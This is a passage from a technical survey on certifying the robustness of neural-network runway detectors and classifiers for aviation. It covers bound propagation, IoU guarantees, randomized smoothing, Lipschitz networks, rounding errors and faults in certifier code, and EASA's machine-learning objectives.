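A positive output means "runway". The image has x = 0.5, and a disturbance can move x to anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6. Then h₁ lies between 0.8 and 1.2, and h₂ lies between 0.7 and 0.9. These bounds put the output between 0.8 − 0.9 = −0.1 and 1.2 − 0.7 = 0.5. Since this range includes negative numbers, the proof fails.

The network is robust here. Both units receive positive inputs throughout the range, so the output is 2x − (x + 0.3) = x − 0.3, which stays between 0.1 and 0.3. The interval method failed to show this because it combined the lowest h₁, which requires x = 0.4, with the highest h₂, which requires x = 0.6. *Certification of Robustness using Intervals*, a programming tutorial, describes intervals as fast to compute but often able to certify only a small part of the data.

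Symbolic methods keep the formulas instead of the numbers, so that shared terms such as x can cancel. No single linear formula describes a ReLU unit whose input may be positive or negative, so the verifier encloses the unit's output between straight lines. If the input lies between −1 and 3, a valid upper line runs from 0 at −1 to 3 at 3. This line is exact at both ends, but at an input of 0 it allows an output of 0.75 when the true output is 0. These errors add up over the layers. CROWN, a widely used method, reduces them by tracing each bound back through all the layers to the input.

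When the bounds are still too loose, the verifier can split the problem, a method called branch and bound. It treats a doubtful unit as passing in one branch and as blocking in the other, which makes the unit exact in both, then recomputes the bounds. With enough splitting the method becomes exact, but the number of branches keeps growing. If only one or two numbers can vary, as with brightness, splitting the range of inputs works better.

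Memory also limits verification. Liu and colleagues estimate that even basic bound propagation may need more than 5,000 GB for a YOLO detector on 640 × 640 pixel images. The runway images in LARD 2.0 have 2.6 times as many pixels.

### Training a network for tight bounds

The width of the interval in the example depends on the weights, even when the function stays the same. Both hidden units receive x, with weights of 2 and 1, and the interval method adds these weights where the true function subtracts them. If h₁ is instead ReLU(x) and h₂ always equals 0.3, the output is still x − 0.3, but the interval method gives a tighter interval of exactly 0.1 to 0.3.

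At each step, certified training computes intervals for the training images and bases the error on the worst output that those intervals allow. Gradient descent therefore tends towards weights that keep the intervals narrow. After training, a proof takes about as long as two runs of the network, one for the centres of the intervals and one for their half-widths.

As with a Lipschitz-constrained network, developers of such a network have to plan for the proof before training, but its layers don't limit how fast the output can change. Training makes narrow intervals likely only on images similar to the training images, so the program has to compute the bounds afresh for each image, and they may be too wide. The allowed perturbation is usually measured in ℓ∞, because an interval for each pixel is exactly an ℓ∞ limit.

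Nirala and Sarkar applied this approach to runways in *Towards Certified Object Detectors* (2025). They modified YOLOv2, an older detector, trained it with interval bounds, and tested it on LARD images cropped to 128 × 128 pixels. Brückner classes the result as a toy model that lacks the structure of full-scale detectors. It is still the closest counterpart to the Lipschitz detectors of Lébé and colleagues, since both groups retrained a runway detector for robustness. Nirala and Sarkar obtained certificates, which the Lipschitz detectors lack, but only on much smaller images.

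### From box edges to overlap

For a detector, bounds on the output give a range for each edge of the box, but the engineer still needs to know the lowest possible IoU with the true runway.

Suppose the true runway box measures 100 × 20 pixels, the network predicts it perfectly, and the verifier proves that no disturbance within the budget can move any edge by more than 2 pixels. The IoU is lowest when the predicted box shrinks by 2 pixels on all four sides. The box then measures 96 × 16 pixels and lies inside the true box, so the IoU is guaranteed to be at least 1,536/2,000 = 0.768 for any disturbance within the budget. If the box instead grows by 2 pixels on all sides, the IoU is 2,000/2,496 = 0.801.

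*Verification for Object Detection* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2024), the first version of VerifIoU, showed why checking the extreme positions of the edges is enough to find the lowest IoU. The IoU falls whenever an edge moves away from its true position, whatever the other edges do, so the lowest value occurs with every edge at one end of its range. If opposite edges can meet, the box may vanish and the lowest IoU is 0.

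A naive calculation gives a much weaker bound because it finds separate ranges for the overlap and the area of the predicted box, then combines the worst of each, even though no box can have both values at once. In the example, the smallest overlap is 1,536 and the largest box is 2,496, so the naive bound is 1,536/(2,000 + 2,496 − 1,536) = 0.52. If the edges can move by 3 pixels, it drops to 0.38, below the usual threshold of 0.5, while the true minimum is still 0.66.

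SSD and most YOLO versions predict a box's centre and size instead of its edges. Suppose the centre can move by 1 pixel in each direction and the width and height can each change by 2. Each edge can then move by up to 2 pixels, so a verifier that uses only the edge limits again gives a lowest IoU of 0.768. But all four edges can't move inwards by 2 at once, because the width and height would each have to shrink by 4, which exceeds the limit of 2. Brückner's method, IoUCert, applies the limits on centre and size directly. Under those limits, the lowest IoU in this example is 0.882.

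IoUCert finds the minimum by checking up to 169 combinations of critical points. On an SSD detector, its bounds were more than 50% tighter than those from edge ranges, which avoided much of the branching. Overall performance was still about the same with either method, because the tighter bounds take longer to compute.

### Verified runway detectors

Cohen and colleagues tested a small network with three convolutional layers and four outputs, one for each coordinate of a single box. They used 40 synthetic LARD images of one airport, Reykjavík, reduced to 256 × 256 pixels, and required an IoU of at least 0.5.

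The share of boxes proved stable depended heavily on the bounding method. With noise of up to 0.0004 per colour value, it was 0% for plain intervals, 8.3% for a hybrid that uses intervals for the inner layers, and 97.2% for CROWN. All three figures use the exact IoU calculation. With the naive one, CROWN's share was only 25%.

On the usual scale, noise of 0.0004 is a tenth of a grey level. At twice that amount, the share of boxes proven stable fell to 27.8%. As with the taxiing classifier, stability was easier to prove for brightness changes. A uniform shift of about one grey level left 94.4% of the boxes provably stable, and a shift of two left 66.7%. The proofs failed mostly when the aircraft was far from the runway, where the box is small and an error of a few pixels matters more.

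Brückner's tests also use brightness, contrast and blur, but on much larger detectors: an SSD with 11.3 million weights and a small YOLOv3 with 8.7 million, both trained on LARD images at 128 × 128 pixels. The table shows how many of 50 correctly detected runways had a proof, with the average time per image in brackets. The budget ε means something different for each disturbance, so only rows with the same disturbance can be compared.

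| Detector | Disturbance | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD | Brightness | 45 (405 s) | 40 (731 s) | 9 (458 s) |
| SSD | Contrast | 47 (171 s) | 42 (359 s) | 30 (886 s) |
| YOLOv3-tiny | Brightness | 50 (108 s) | 50 (191 s) | 42 (381 s) |
| YOLOv3-tiny | Contrast | 50 (101 s) | 50 (168 s) | 43 (350 s) |
| YOLOv3-tiny | Motion blur | 50 (8 s) | 50 (11 s) | 50 (75 s) |

The program found either a proof or a counterexample for every case in the table. Moving from a network with four outputs to a recognisable detector is a large step, but three conditions made it possible. First, each disturbance has a single free parameter, and the runway tests include no noise that varies from pixel to pixel. Second, each image contains one runway, so the verifier only has to track the boxes that could have the highest confidence and can ignore most of the filtering of duplicates.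 Third, the detectors use average pooling, which is linear, instead of max pooling, so they differ slightly from the ones an engineer would otherwise have trained.

Image size also matters. A runway that covers 7 × 16 pixels in a 1024 × 1024 image shrinks to about 1 × 2 pixels at 128 × 128, so a proof about the distant part of an approach would mean little even if the verifier produced one.

Predicting the box is also only the first stage of a landing system. Cohen and colleagues compared their results with earlier proofs by Kouvaros and colleagues for a second-stage network, which finds key points on the runway. The first stage could tolerate noise of 0.0002 per colour value with all the tested images staying stable, but the second could tolerate only 0.00000001. Together they could tolerate no more than the weaker stage. Cohen and colleagues describe this way of combining the results as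 naive, and it may overstate the noise the system can tolerate, because the second stage works on a crop around the box and a disturbance that moves the box also changes the crop.

### Moving the camera

When a camera turns slightly, many pixels change by a large amount, especially along edges. An ℓ2 or ℓ∞ ball around the original image that is large enough to contain the new one would also contain many images that no camera movement could produce, and no useful network is robust to all of them.

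*Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (Durand, Gariel and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes the camera's movement itself. For a flat scene such as a runway, a formula gives each pixel's new value from the camera's shift or rotation. For pure rotations, the formula holds for any scene. As the camera moves, each pixel's value traces a curve, which the team encloses between straight lines that are passed to a verifier.

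To be sure that the curve stays within the lines even between the sampled points, the program uses a Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast a pixel's value can change with the movement. If the value can change by at most 2 per degree, then between two samples 0.1° apart it can rise at most 0.1 above their average. If this bound is not precise enough, the program samples more points.

Durand and colleagues applied this to a small network that decides whether a runway is visible, trained on LARD images reduced to 32 × 32 pixels. The network classified about 91% of its test images correctly. They could certify only 16% of the test images for camera shifts of 10 cm, and 1% for rotations of 1°. A sideways turn of 1° moves the centre of a 32-pixel-wide image by about half a pixel if the camera has a 60° field of view.

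These are poor results for small movements, but they do not prove that the network fails in all the other cases. The lines leave some room around each curve, so the verifier also has to rule out errors on pictures that the camera could not take. The network was not trained for robustness either, although its training included rotated and shifted images.

The method is also slow. On a standard benchmark of 32 × 32 photographs, computing the pixel bounds took an average of 1,859 seconds, and verifying the network took an average of 41 more.

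### Guarantees from random samples

Randomized smoothing takes a vote over noisy copies of an image, and SegCertify uses it for pixel maps. It is closely related to the Lipschitz approach because it produces a Lipschitz function from any network. If a class wins a fraction p of all possible noisy copies, with noise of strength σ, then σ·Φ⁻¹(p) is a 1-Lipschitz function of the image. The class keeps its majority as long as this value is positive, so the value is a certified radius.

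Box coordinates are numbers, so smoothing has to combine them with a mean or median instead of counting votes. Chiang and colleagues explain why the mean is a poor choice. Suppose a coordinate can lie anywhere from 0 to 1,024 and its mean over the noisy copies is 512. With σ = 0.25 and a budget of 0.36, the theory for means guarantees only that the mean stays between about 77 and 947, even if the copies agree almost perfectly. The median's limits depend on the spread of the actual results, so they are much tighter when the copies agree. If the copies scatter around the median in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 pixels, the median can move by at most 2.9 pixels.

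Certification requires 2,000 runs of the detector for each image, which takes 20 seconds if each run takes 10 milliseconds. The guarantee applies to the smoothed detector rather than the original, and it holds with a chosen confidence, here 99.999% for each limit. Chiang and colleagues did not retrain the detector, but they had to use a second network to remove most of the noise from each copy. Without that step, the best certified average precision fell from an already low 4.18 to 0.44.

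Liu and colleagues use random samples differently and leave the detector unchanged. They draw disturbed images at random, estimate from them how far each output can vary, and use an exact solver to check whether duplicate removal could lose the object anywhere within that range. If it could, they test whether the detector can produce the dangerous output and, if not, narrow the range.

The method's sample-size formula requires about 29,000 runs of the program for 99.9% confidence that at least 99.9% of random disturbances keep the outputs within the estimated range. This guarantee covers random disturbances, such as sensor noise, but not an attacker, who would look for disturbances in the remaining 0.1%.

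### How the approaches compare

The approaches differ in too many ways to be ranked by a single score. The image sizes in this table come from the experiments described so far, and only the first three rows and the camera results concern aircraft networks.

| Approach | Disturbances | Guarantee | Image size reached | Cost per image | Retraining | What it can express |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
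| Exact solver | ℓ∞ noise, brightness, contrast | Exact, if it finishes | 32 × 32 | Minutes to hours | No | Any condition made of linear parts |
| Bound propagation, with or without branching | ℓ∞ noise, brightness, contrast, blur, camera motion | Certain | 128 × 128 for SSD, 256 × 256 for a small network | Seconds to many minutes | No, but some layers may need replacing | Labels, box overlap, confidence |
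| Certified interval training | ℓ∞ noise | Certain | 128 × 128 | About two network runs | Yes | Labels and boxes |
| Randomized smoothing | ℓ2 | With chosen confidence, for the smoothed network | Full-size photographs | Dozens to thousands of runs | Not strictly, but noise training or a denoiser helps | Labels, pixel maps, boxes |
| Random sampling | Any that a program can draw at random | For most disturbances, with chosen confidence | Full-size YOLO inputs | Thousands of runs | No | Disappearing objects, including duplicate removal |
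| Lipschitz-constrained network | Usually ℓ2 | Certain | 1024 × 1024 | One network run | Yes | Labels, pixel maps, prediction sets |

Converting between norms makes some of the numbers comparable. If each of n colour values changes by up to r, the ℓ2 length of the disturbance is at most r·√n, so an ℓ2 certificate with that radius covers ℓ∞ noise of size r. For the 256 × 256 images of Cohen and colleagues, noise of 0.0004 requires a radius of 0.18, slightly more than the usual benchmark budget of 0.14 for Lipschitz classifiers. At this noise level, a Lipschitz certificate could give a similar guarantee in a fraction of the time, at least for a network that predicts a label.

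The result is different for the taxiing classifier. An ℓ2 certificate needs a radius of 1.6 to cover noise of up to 0.05 on each of 32 × 32 grey pixels. On CIFAR-10, whose images have the same height and width, the best Lipschitz networks fail to certify about half the images even at a radius of 0.42. Elboher and colleagues proved 21% of their images stable against the 0.05 noise, for a network not trained for robustness. The tasks differ, and four classes are easier to separate than ten, but the comparison suggests that an ℓ2 certificate is a poor substitute when the engineer needs a guarantee in ℓ∞.

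A verifier's main advantage is that it can check the specific property an engineer cares about on an existing network, whether that concerns brightness, blur, camera rotation or bounding-box overlap. A Lipschitz certificate reduces all these to the norm of the change, and a moderate change in brightness soon exceeds any radius it can certify. A verifier can also return a counterexample, an image that developers can study or add to the training data.

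Lipschitz-constrained networks are better suited to large images and to use in flight. Computing a certificate takes no longer than running the network, so the software can do it for every frame. With verifiers that take minutes, engineers can only check a sample of images in advance, and those proofs do not cover the different images the camera will take in flight. A Lipschitz bound holds for every possible image, although the radius it gives may be small.

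Like the Lipschitz approach, certified interval training is fast but requires retraining the network. It may suit ℓ∞ noise better, but no published test compares it with a Lipschitz network on the same runway images. Smoothing remains the choice for a large network that can't be retrained and does not need to run quickly.

### Running verifiers on 1-Lipschitz networks

The simplest way to combine the two approaches is to try the Lipschitz certificate first, since it takes almost no computation, and to run a verifier only on the images whose certified radius is too small.

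A verifier could also examine the constrained network itself, and most of its layers pose no obstacle. Orthogonal convolutions are ordinary convolutions after training. GroupSort with pairs consists of linear pieces, and one ReLU per pair is enough to express it:

max(a, b) = b + ReLU(a − b), min(a, b) = a − ReLU(a − b).

ℓ2-norm pooling is harder because it contains squares and a root, so the verifier would have to enclose it between lines or the designers would have to avoid it.

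Plain intervals would give loose bounds on such a network. If an orthogonal layer rotates a pair of values by 45°, each output is 0.707 times the sum or difference of the two inputs, so an interval of half-width r becomes one of half-width 1.414·r. After ten such layers in a row, the intervals are 32 times as wide, even though the combined rotation of 450° only swaps the two values and changes one sign. Intervals cannot represent the ℓ2 length that orthogonal layers preserve, so the verifier would need symbolic bounds.

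The known Lipschitz constant could make those bounds tighter. In a network built from 1-Lipschitz layers, an input disturbance of length ε can change the difference between two values in the same layer by at most √2·ε. With ε = 0.1, any GroupSort pair whose values are more than about 0.14 apart keeps its order, so the verifier does not have to branch on it. If the values in most pairs are that far apart, this could remove a large share of the cases the verifier has to check.

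Detectors may gain the most from verification after training. The box head of LipSSD, the constrained detector of Lébé and colleagues, is unconstrained, but engineers could calculate after training how far a disturbance can move its outputs. Brückner's IoU calculation takes such limits as input, however they were obtained, and handles the exponential function that SSD applies to a box's width and height. Combining the two could certify the position of a single box if the limits are tight enough, but would not cover duplicate removal.

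ANITI's chair on 1-Lipschitz networks plans to evaluate how far Lipschitz guarantees and formal methods complement each other. It intends to do this by extending DECOMON, an open-source library from Airbus that computes bounds on a network's outputs. Cohen and colleagues list DECOMON among the tools that could supply the box ranges for their overlap calculation. Mélanie Ducoffe, who wrote the library, is a co-chair and worked on VerifIoU and the study of the taxiing classifier. The chair does not name a runway detector as a test case in its plan.

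## When the computed guarantee is wrong

The proof that turns a margin into a certified radius assumes exact real arithmetic and an exact Lipschitz constant L. A program rounds its numbers and often has to estimate L. Because it divides the margin by L, an underestimate makes the radius too large, and the network may then change its answer inside the certified region. An overestimate only makes the radius smaller than necessary.

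### Bounds from below and from above

Power iteration approaches a layer's largest singular value, also called its spectral norm, from below, because the layer cannot stretch any trial vector by more than this value. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) points out that the method may not converge if the random starting vector is perpendicular to the direction that the layer stretches most.

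Gram iteration, which Delattre, Barthélemy and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration*, approaches the value from above:

1. Replace the matrix M by MᵀM, which squares every singular value. Repeat this n times.
2. Compute the Frobenius norm of the result, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. This also equals the square root of the sum of the squared singular values, so it is never smaller than the largest one.
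3. Take the square root n times to undo the squaring.

Repeated squaring makes the largest singular value dominate the sum, so the overestimate shrinks quickly. The table shows both methods on a matrix with singular values of 1 and 0.9. Power iteration starts from a vector with equal components along the two singular directions.

| Steps | Power iteration | Gram iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.951 | 1.345 |
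| 1 | 0.962 | 1.134 |
| 2 | 0.971 | 1.046 |
| 3 | 0.979 | 1.011 |
| 4 | 0.985 | 1.001 |

If a program stopped power iteration after one step and divided the weights by 0.962, the layer's true constant would be about 1.04. Ten such layers could amplify a disturbance by up to 48%.

The Frobenius norm without iteration is also a valid bound, but it is far too loose. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) found that simple bounds of this kind were 4 to 16 times too large for each hidden layer, and that their product over a whole network was between ten thousand and ten billion times too large.

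### Small errors in many layers

Orthogonalisation also stops after a fixed number of steps, which leaves singular values close to 1 but not equal to it, and these errors multiply across layers. If each of 50 layers has a constant of 1.005, an error of 0.5%, the network's constant can reach 1.28. The guaranteed radius would then be only 0.11 where the reported radius is 0.14. With errors of 0.01% per layer, the network's constant is at most 1.005.

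These figures are realistic. The tests in DEEL's Orthogonium library usually allow errors of up to 0.0001, but Boissin and colleagues allow up to 0.005 for some methods.

The figure of 1.28 assumes that every error raises a layer's Lipschitz constant above 1. This can happen with the truncated series in skew orthogonal convolution (SOC), but Björck's iteration keeps the constant at or below 1, apart from rounding. In either case, an engineer can measure each layer's constant after training and divide the margin by the product of these constants instead of assuming that the product is 1. If the product is 1.005, this shortens the radius by only half a percent.

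### Mistakes in published code

A wrong formula can cause a larger error than an approximation. The Householder activation reflects some groups of values and leaves others unchanged, so it should preserve length. Boissin and colleagues found that the original version, published by Singla and Feizi, lacked a factor of 1/√2 and so had a Lipschitz constant of √2. In a network with ten of these activations, the true constant could be up to 32 times the assumed one. With the factor restored, all singular values were within 0.00001 of 1.

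Tobler and colleagues found three faults in the code for GloRo, a method from Klas Leino and colleagues for training "globally robust" networks. GloRo estimates a network's Lipschitz constants during training and uses them to enlarge the margins and, later, to issue certificates.

One fault was in the power iteration. To rescale the trial vector to length 1, the program divides it by its length plus 0.000000001, a term added to avoid dividing by zero. In a layer with very small weights, the vector can be much shorter than 0.000000001, so the rescaled vector is too short and the estimate is too low.

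To exploit this, the team took a handwritten-digit (MNIST) classifier with 98.45% accuracy and no robustness training. They repeatedly halved the weights of the second-to-last layer and doubled those of the last. These changes cancel, so the network's true Lipschitz constant stayed about the same, but the program underestimated the constant of the layer with the smaller weights. It reported a certified accuracy of 98.42% at ε = 1.58, or about 14 grey levels per pixel. Attacks within this limit succeeded on 8,682 of the certified images.

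Another fault occurred when classes tied for the highest score. To find the margin, the program should have compared the winning class's score with those of all the other classes, but it left out every class that had the winning score. If all the scores were equal, no classes remained to compare, and the program certified the answer at any perturbation budget, although the true margin was 0. An attacker who knew the weights could search for an input that produced such a tie. The third fault was a rounding error that gave networks with extremely small weights a Lipschitz constant of 0, and so an infinite certified radius.

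These faults hardly affected networks trained in the normal way. On three such networks, GloRo's certified accuracy was 0.01 to 0.22 percentage points higher than the figure from a program proved correct. The faults matter more to a manufacturer that gets a network from a supplier, because someone could tamper with the weights without changing the network's answers.

### A certifier with a proof

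Tobler and colleagues wrote a certifier in Dafny, a programming language whose tools check a mathematical proof of the code. The program computes upper bounds once per network, using Gram iteration, then compares each image's margins with them. It uses exact fractions, and when it shortens them to 16 decimal places, it adds the resulting error to the bound. The proof covers the code but assumes a few standard facts about matrices.

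Computing the bounds with exact fractions is slow. It took 17 minutes for the MNIST network and 19 hours for a CIFAR-10 network, although each image then took only about 8 milliseconds. The certifier works only on dense ReLU networks without biases (the fixed numbers that a layer adds to its sums), so it cannot check the convolutional networks used for runways. Its guarantee also depends on the network running in exact arithmetic, which no deployed network does.

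### Rounding inside the network

A network that runs on rounded numbers is not a Lipschitz function. If a program rounds to two decimal places, inputs of 0.0049 and 0.0051 become 0 and 0.01, so their difference grows fiftyfold, from 0.0002 to 0.01. This factor increases without limit as the two inputs approach 0.005 from opposite sides.

Murray tested whether this could invalidate certificates from the Dafny program. For each of the three networks, he found 30 pairs of inputs where the program certified one input, but the network, running in 32-bit arithmetic, classified the other differently even though it was within the certified budget. The budgets at which certificates failed were at most 0.000002 in 32-bit arithmetic and about 0.0004 to 0.009 in 16-bit arithmetic. A search among ordinary 8-bit images found no failures at the usual budgets of 0.141 to 0.3.

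The result changed when Murray tampered with the weights. He added a million to every value in the last hidden layer and changed the output layer to subtract the effect. In exact arithmetic this changes almost nothing. But 32-bit floating-point numbers near a million are 0.0625 apart, so adding a million to 0.3 and subtracting it again gives 0.3125. The altered MNIST network was still 98.33% accurate, and the Dafny program certified 9,549 of 10,000 test images at ε = 0.3. For 24 of those, Murray found another image within ε that the network classified differently. With similar changes, 2.5% of the certificates failed for a clothing classifier and 7.9% for the CIFAR-10 network. The search can miss failures, so the true numbers may be higher.

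Murray's solution keeps the Lipschitz constant of the exact network and adds a separate allowance for rounding. An image passes at budget ε if

M − L·ε − E₁ − E₂ > 0,

where M is the computed margin and L is the most by which the exact margin can change per unit of disturbance (√2 for a 1-Lipschitz network). E₁ limits the rounding error in the margin for the original image, and E₂ limits it for every image within ε. A margin of 0.7 passes at ε = 0.49 with 0.007 to spare in exact arithmetic, but fails if E₁ and E₂ are 0.005 each.

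The program calculates these limits layer by layer. Each layer can magnify the error it receives by roughly its Lipschitz constant, and adds new error in proportion to the size of the values it handles. A variant for use before deployment also runs the network in 64-bit arithmetic and measures part of the error instead of assuming the worst case. The table gives the percentage of test images certified, whether or not the label is correct. EMNIST-ByClass contains handwritten characters in 62 classes.

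| Network | ε | Exact arithmetic assumed | Rounding included | Rounding partly measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.74 | 95.50 | 95.65 |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 83.65 | 82.16 | 82.98 |
| EMNIST-ByClass | 0.3 | 86.17 | 85.01 | 85.66 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 46.12 | 18.90 | 32.95 |

The loss is small except on CIFAR-10. Murray traces the loss to the length of the input relative to ε, because longer inputs lead to larger rounding errors. This ratio is 35 for EMNIST-ByClass and 207 for CIFAR-10. Network size does not explain the difference, since both networks have the same hidden layers. At ε = 1, the ratio would be about 890 for a 1024 × 1024 runway image in uniform mid-grey. The allowance for rounding could therefore cause a large loss on runway images. However, Murray tested only dense networks, and convolutions add up fewer terms than dense layers do, which should reduce the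 error.

### Padding

The proofs in *An Adaptive Orthogonal Convolution Scheme for Efficient and Flexible CNN Architectures* all assume circular padding, although the bound of DEEL's adaptive orthogonal convolution (AOC) also holds with zero padding. The bound can fail if the padding repeats the border pixels. With a border one pixel wide, a corner pixel enters the layer four times, so the padding alone can double the length of a disturbance to that pixel.

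The proofs for SOC also assume circular padding, but its original code pads with zeros. The code pads and crops the image again for every term of its series, so the argument that covers zero padding in a single convolution does not apply directly. Boissin and colleagues find it hard to say how this mismatch affects the layer's constant. Their own tests are also incomplete, because PyTorch does not support circular padding for transposed convolutions.

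### Lower precision and embedded hardware

Aircraft computers may run networks at lower precision than was used in training, to save time and power. Murray's method certified nothing for 16-bit numbers. Its error bound depends on the number of terms in each sum multiplied by the relative rounding error, and becomes useless once this product reaches 1. The product is 1.5 for the 3,072 inputs of a CIFAR-10 image. This is a limit of the proof, and a 16-bit network may still be robust. Many accelerators multiply 16-bit numbers but add the products in 32 bits, which is more accurate. Murray leaves this mixed-precision arithmetic to future work, along with fused operations and hardware-specific code.

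Training precision can also affect the guarantee. LipNeXt uses reduced precision to save computation. Brau and colleagues note that its Lipschitz constant therefore depends on the arithmetic of the whole pipeline, so making only the certification step exact would not be enough.

Standard software can depart from the usual rounding rules. Murray found that TensorFlow replaces extremely small 32-bit numbers with zero and offers no supported way to turn this off. He extended the theory to cover the extra error, which is tiny, but did not check that part of the proof by computer.

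Quantisation stores numbers as small integers, and rounding the weights this way changes a layer's Lipschitz constant. Suppose an orthogonal 64 × 64 matrix, whose constant is 1, has weights between −0.25 and 0.25. Storing them in 8 bits moves each by up to about 0.001, so the Frobenius norm of the error is at most about 0.064 and the layer's constant is at most about 1.064. The actual increase is usually much smaller because the errors rarely reinforce one another, and recalculating the constant from the rounded weights would show how large it is.

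Rounding the values that pass between layers creates jumps, which no Lipschitz constant can bound. A certificate would need an added error term like Murray's, but his analysis covers floating-point numbers, not integers. Some verification methods bound the difference between a network and its quantised version, but according to Murray, they assume exact arithmetic for both.

### Checking the exported network

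Because AOC layers export as ordinary convolutions, an engineer can check the file that will run on the aircraft, whatever happened during training:

1. Read the weights from the exported file, so that the check includes any rounding during export.
2. Compute an upper bound on each linear layer's constant, using the padding, stride and image size of the final network.
3. Multiply these bounds together with the known constants of the activation and pooling layers.
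4. Subtract an allowance for rounding from each margin before dividing by the result and by √2.

For the linear layers, Orthogonium's tests compute all the singular values on 8 × 8 images. Images this small also help reveal padding errors, because the border makes up a large part of them. The full calculation is impractical for larger images, so a second method computes bounds instead. Boissin and colleagues check this method against the full calculation.

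For activations and residual blocks, the tests measure how strongly the layer amplifies small changes around sampled inputs. For layers with learned weights, they repeat the measurement after ten training steps. These measurements are enough to reveal a missing factor of √2, but they cannot prove that no other input would cause a larger change. Activations therefore still need a proof on paper, though the proof for GroupSort is short.

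Murray computes the upper bounds by running Gram iteration in fast 64-bit arithmetic and adding a proven limit on its rounding error. For the CIFAR-10 network, this took 19.5 seconds instead of many hours, and the bounds agreed with the exact ones to about ten decimal places. A proof assistant has checked the mathematics, but nobody has formally verified the Python program. Engineers therefore have to choose between Tobler and colleagues' slow but formally verified program and Murray's fast one, which also covers rounding inside the network. Murray expects his theory to extend to zero-padded convolutions if the bounds on their spectral norms are sound.

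### Whether a general verifier is safer

Verification programs have the same problem with rounding. Kai Jia and Martin Rinard showed in 2021 that exact verifiers can certify a network as robust even when it misclassifies a nearby input in practice. Other researchers have built networks with backdoors that activate only when the computer adds numbers in a particular order. According to Murray, most verifiers still assume exact arithmetic, including Marabou, which checked the Airbus taxiing classifier.

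ERAN is one of the few verifiers that allow for rounding, but it loses many of its proofs by doing so. Murray compared it with his certifier on five image classifiers in 32-bit arithmetic, using a setting that undercounted ERAN's rounding errors. ERAN kept 99.6% of its certified accuracy on MNIST but only 1.3% to 70.0% on the other four. Murray's certifier kept 76.6% on CIFAR-10 and at least 98.3% on the other four. It took 2 to 16 milliseconds per image on a laptop, while ERAN took 92 to 547 on a graphics processor, even though ERAN was checking a smaller set of disturbances. With exact arithmetic assumed, ERAN's more detailed analysis certified more than Murray's program on CIFAR-10 (41.26% against 35.95%).

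For a classifier, a Lipschitz certificate is easier to check than the output of a general verifier. Most of the work is computing spectral norms, which a second program can recompute, and the rest is a subtraction and a comparison for each class. Murray's certifier has about 2,000 lines of code. A general verifier has to analyse the network again for every image, and proving it correct would be far harder than proving the certifier correct. Anyone can confirm a counterexample from the verifier by running the network, but there is no such simple test when it reports that the network is robust.

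A mistake in the Lipschitz constant, however, affects every certificate computed for the network. Independently recalculating the constant from the exported weights is therefore worth the few minutes it takes. Layer tests and upper bounds already exist for DEEL's convolutional networks, but neither the Dafny proof nor Murray's experiments cover convolutions.

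## What the guarantee offers to aircraft certification

A robustness certificate helps a manufacturer get a runway detector approved only if the regulator accepts the certificate as evidence. EASA has published objectives for machine learning in aviation, and a Lipschitz bound is well suited to some of them, particularly those on small input disturbances and on moving a trained network to the aircraft's computer. Most of the objectives concern other matters, such as training data and whether the network's answers are correct. In 2026, the European rules and the industry standard were still drafts.

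### Why learned components strain the usual process

Manufacturers normally develop aircraft software under the DO-178C standard. Engineers break down what the system must do into increasingly detailed requirements and write code to meet each one, so that they can trace every piece of code back to a requirement. They also derive tests from the requirements and measure which parts of the code those tests run. Code that no test runs may indicate a missing requirement or an unintended function.

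These checks reveal little about a neural network. Its code is a short program that multiplies, adds and compares numbers, and processing a single image runs almost all of it, so one test can give nearly full code coverage. The network's behaviour comes from millions of weights, and no engineer can say which ones meet a requirement to find the runway from 6,000 m away.

The requirements are also incomplete, because nobody can write down what every runway looks like in pixels. The training images therefore become, in effect, part of the specification. In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) warned that engineers may be unable to describe such behaviour fully by breaking down requirements.

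Warwick reported in *Standards Developers Identify Concerns, Next Steps For Certifying AI* that SAE International and EUROCAE, which write many of the industry's standards, had similarly found the existing standards inadequate for certifying AI in safety-critical systems.

The usual process can still work for less critical functions. Aviation software has assurance levels from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it has no effect on safety. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier work showed some machine learning systems, including one that classifies runway signs, can meet conventional requirements up to level C. Levels A and B need methods designed for machine learning.

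### What EASA asks for

EASA sets out its approach, called learning assurance, in Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024. Engineers often draw the conventional process as a V, with requirements down one side and tests up the other. EASA adds steps for data, training and checking the trained model, which turn the V into a W. The developer then converts the trained model into an "inference model" that runs on the aircraft's hardware, and verifies it again.

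EASA separates stability from robustness. Stability concerns disturbances expected in operation, such as sensor noise. Robustness concerns adversarial examples, adverse conditions such as snow and fog, and images from outside the operational design domain (ODD), which is the set of conditions for which the network is designed.

These are the objectives closest to what a Lipschitz bound can offer:

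| Objective | What the applicant should do | Evidence EASA anticipates |
|---|---|---|
| LM-02 | Set "model robustness and stability metrics and acceptable levels" | Disturbance levels representative of the ODD |
| LM-04 | Provide "quantifiable generalisation bounds" | Learning theory, or a large test set |
| LM-11 | Analyse "the stability of the learning algorithms" | Effects of changed training data or starting weights |
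| LM-12 | Verify "the stability of the trained model, covering the whole AI/ML constituent ODD" | Cases with input noise, both normal and extreme |
| LM-13 | Verify "the robustness of the trained model in adverse conditions" | Weather, out-of-domain and adversarial cases; formal methods |
| IMP-06 | Verify that conversion "has not adversely altered the defined model properties" | Specific methods, such as formal ones |
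| IMP-09 and IMP-10 | Verify stability and robustness again on the inference model | Cases similar to those for LM-12 and LM-13 |

Formal methods prove properties mathematically. EASA considers them promising for LM-13 but says that current ones appear "limited to local evaluations", which usually means proofs about the neighbourhood of one input. Its example is a solver that searches for adversarial inputs, which the developers then add to the training data. So EASA had post-hoc verification in mind, partly to find counterexamples.

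### The status of the documents

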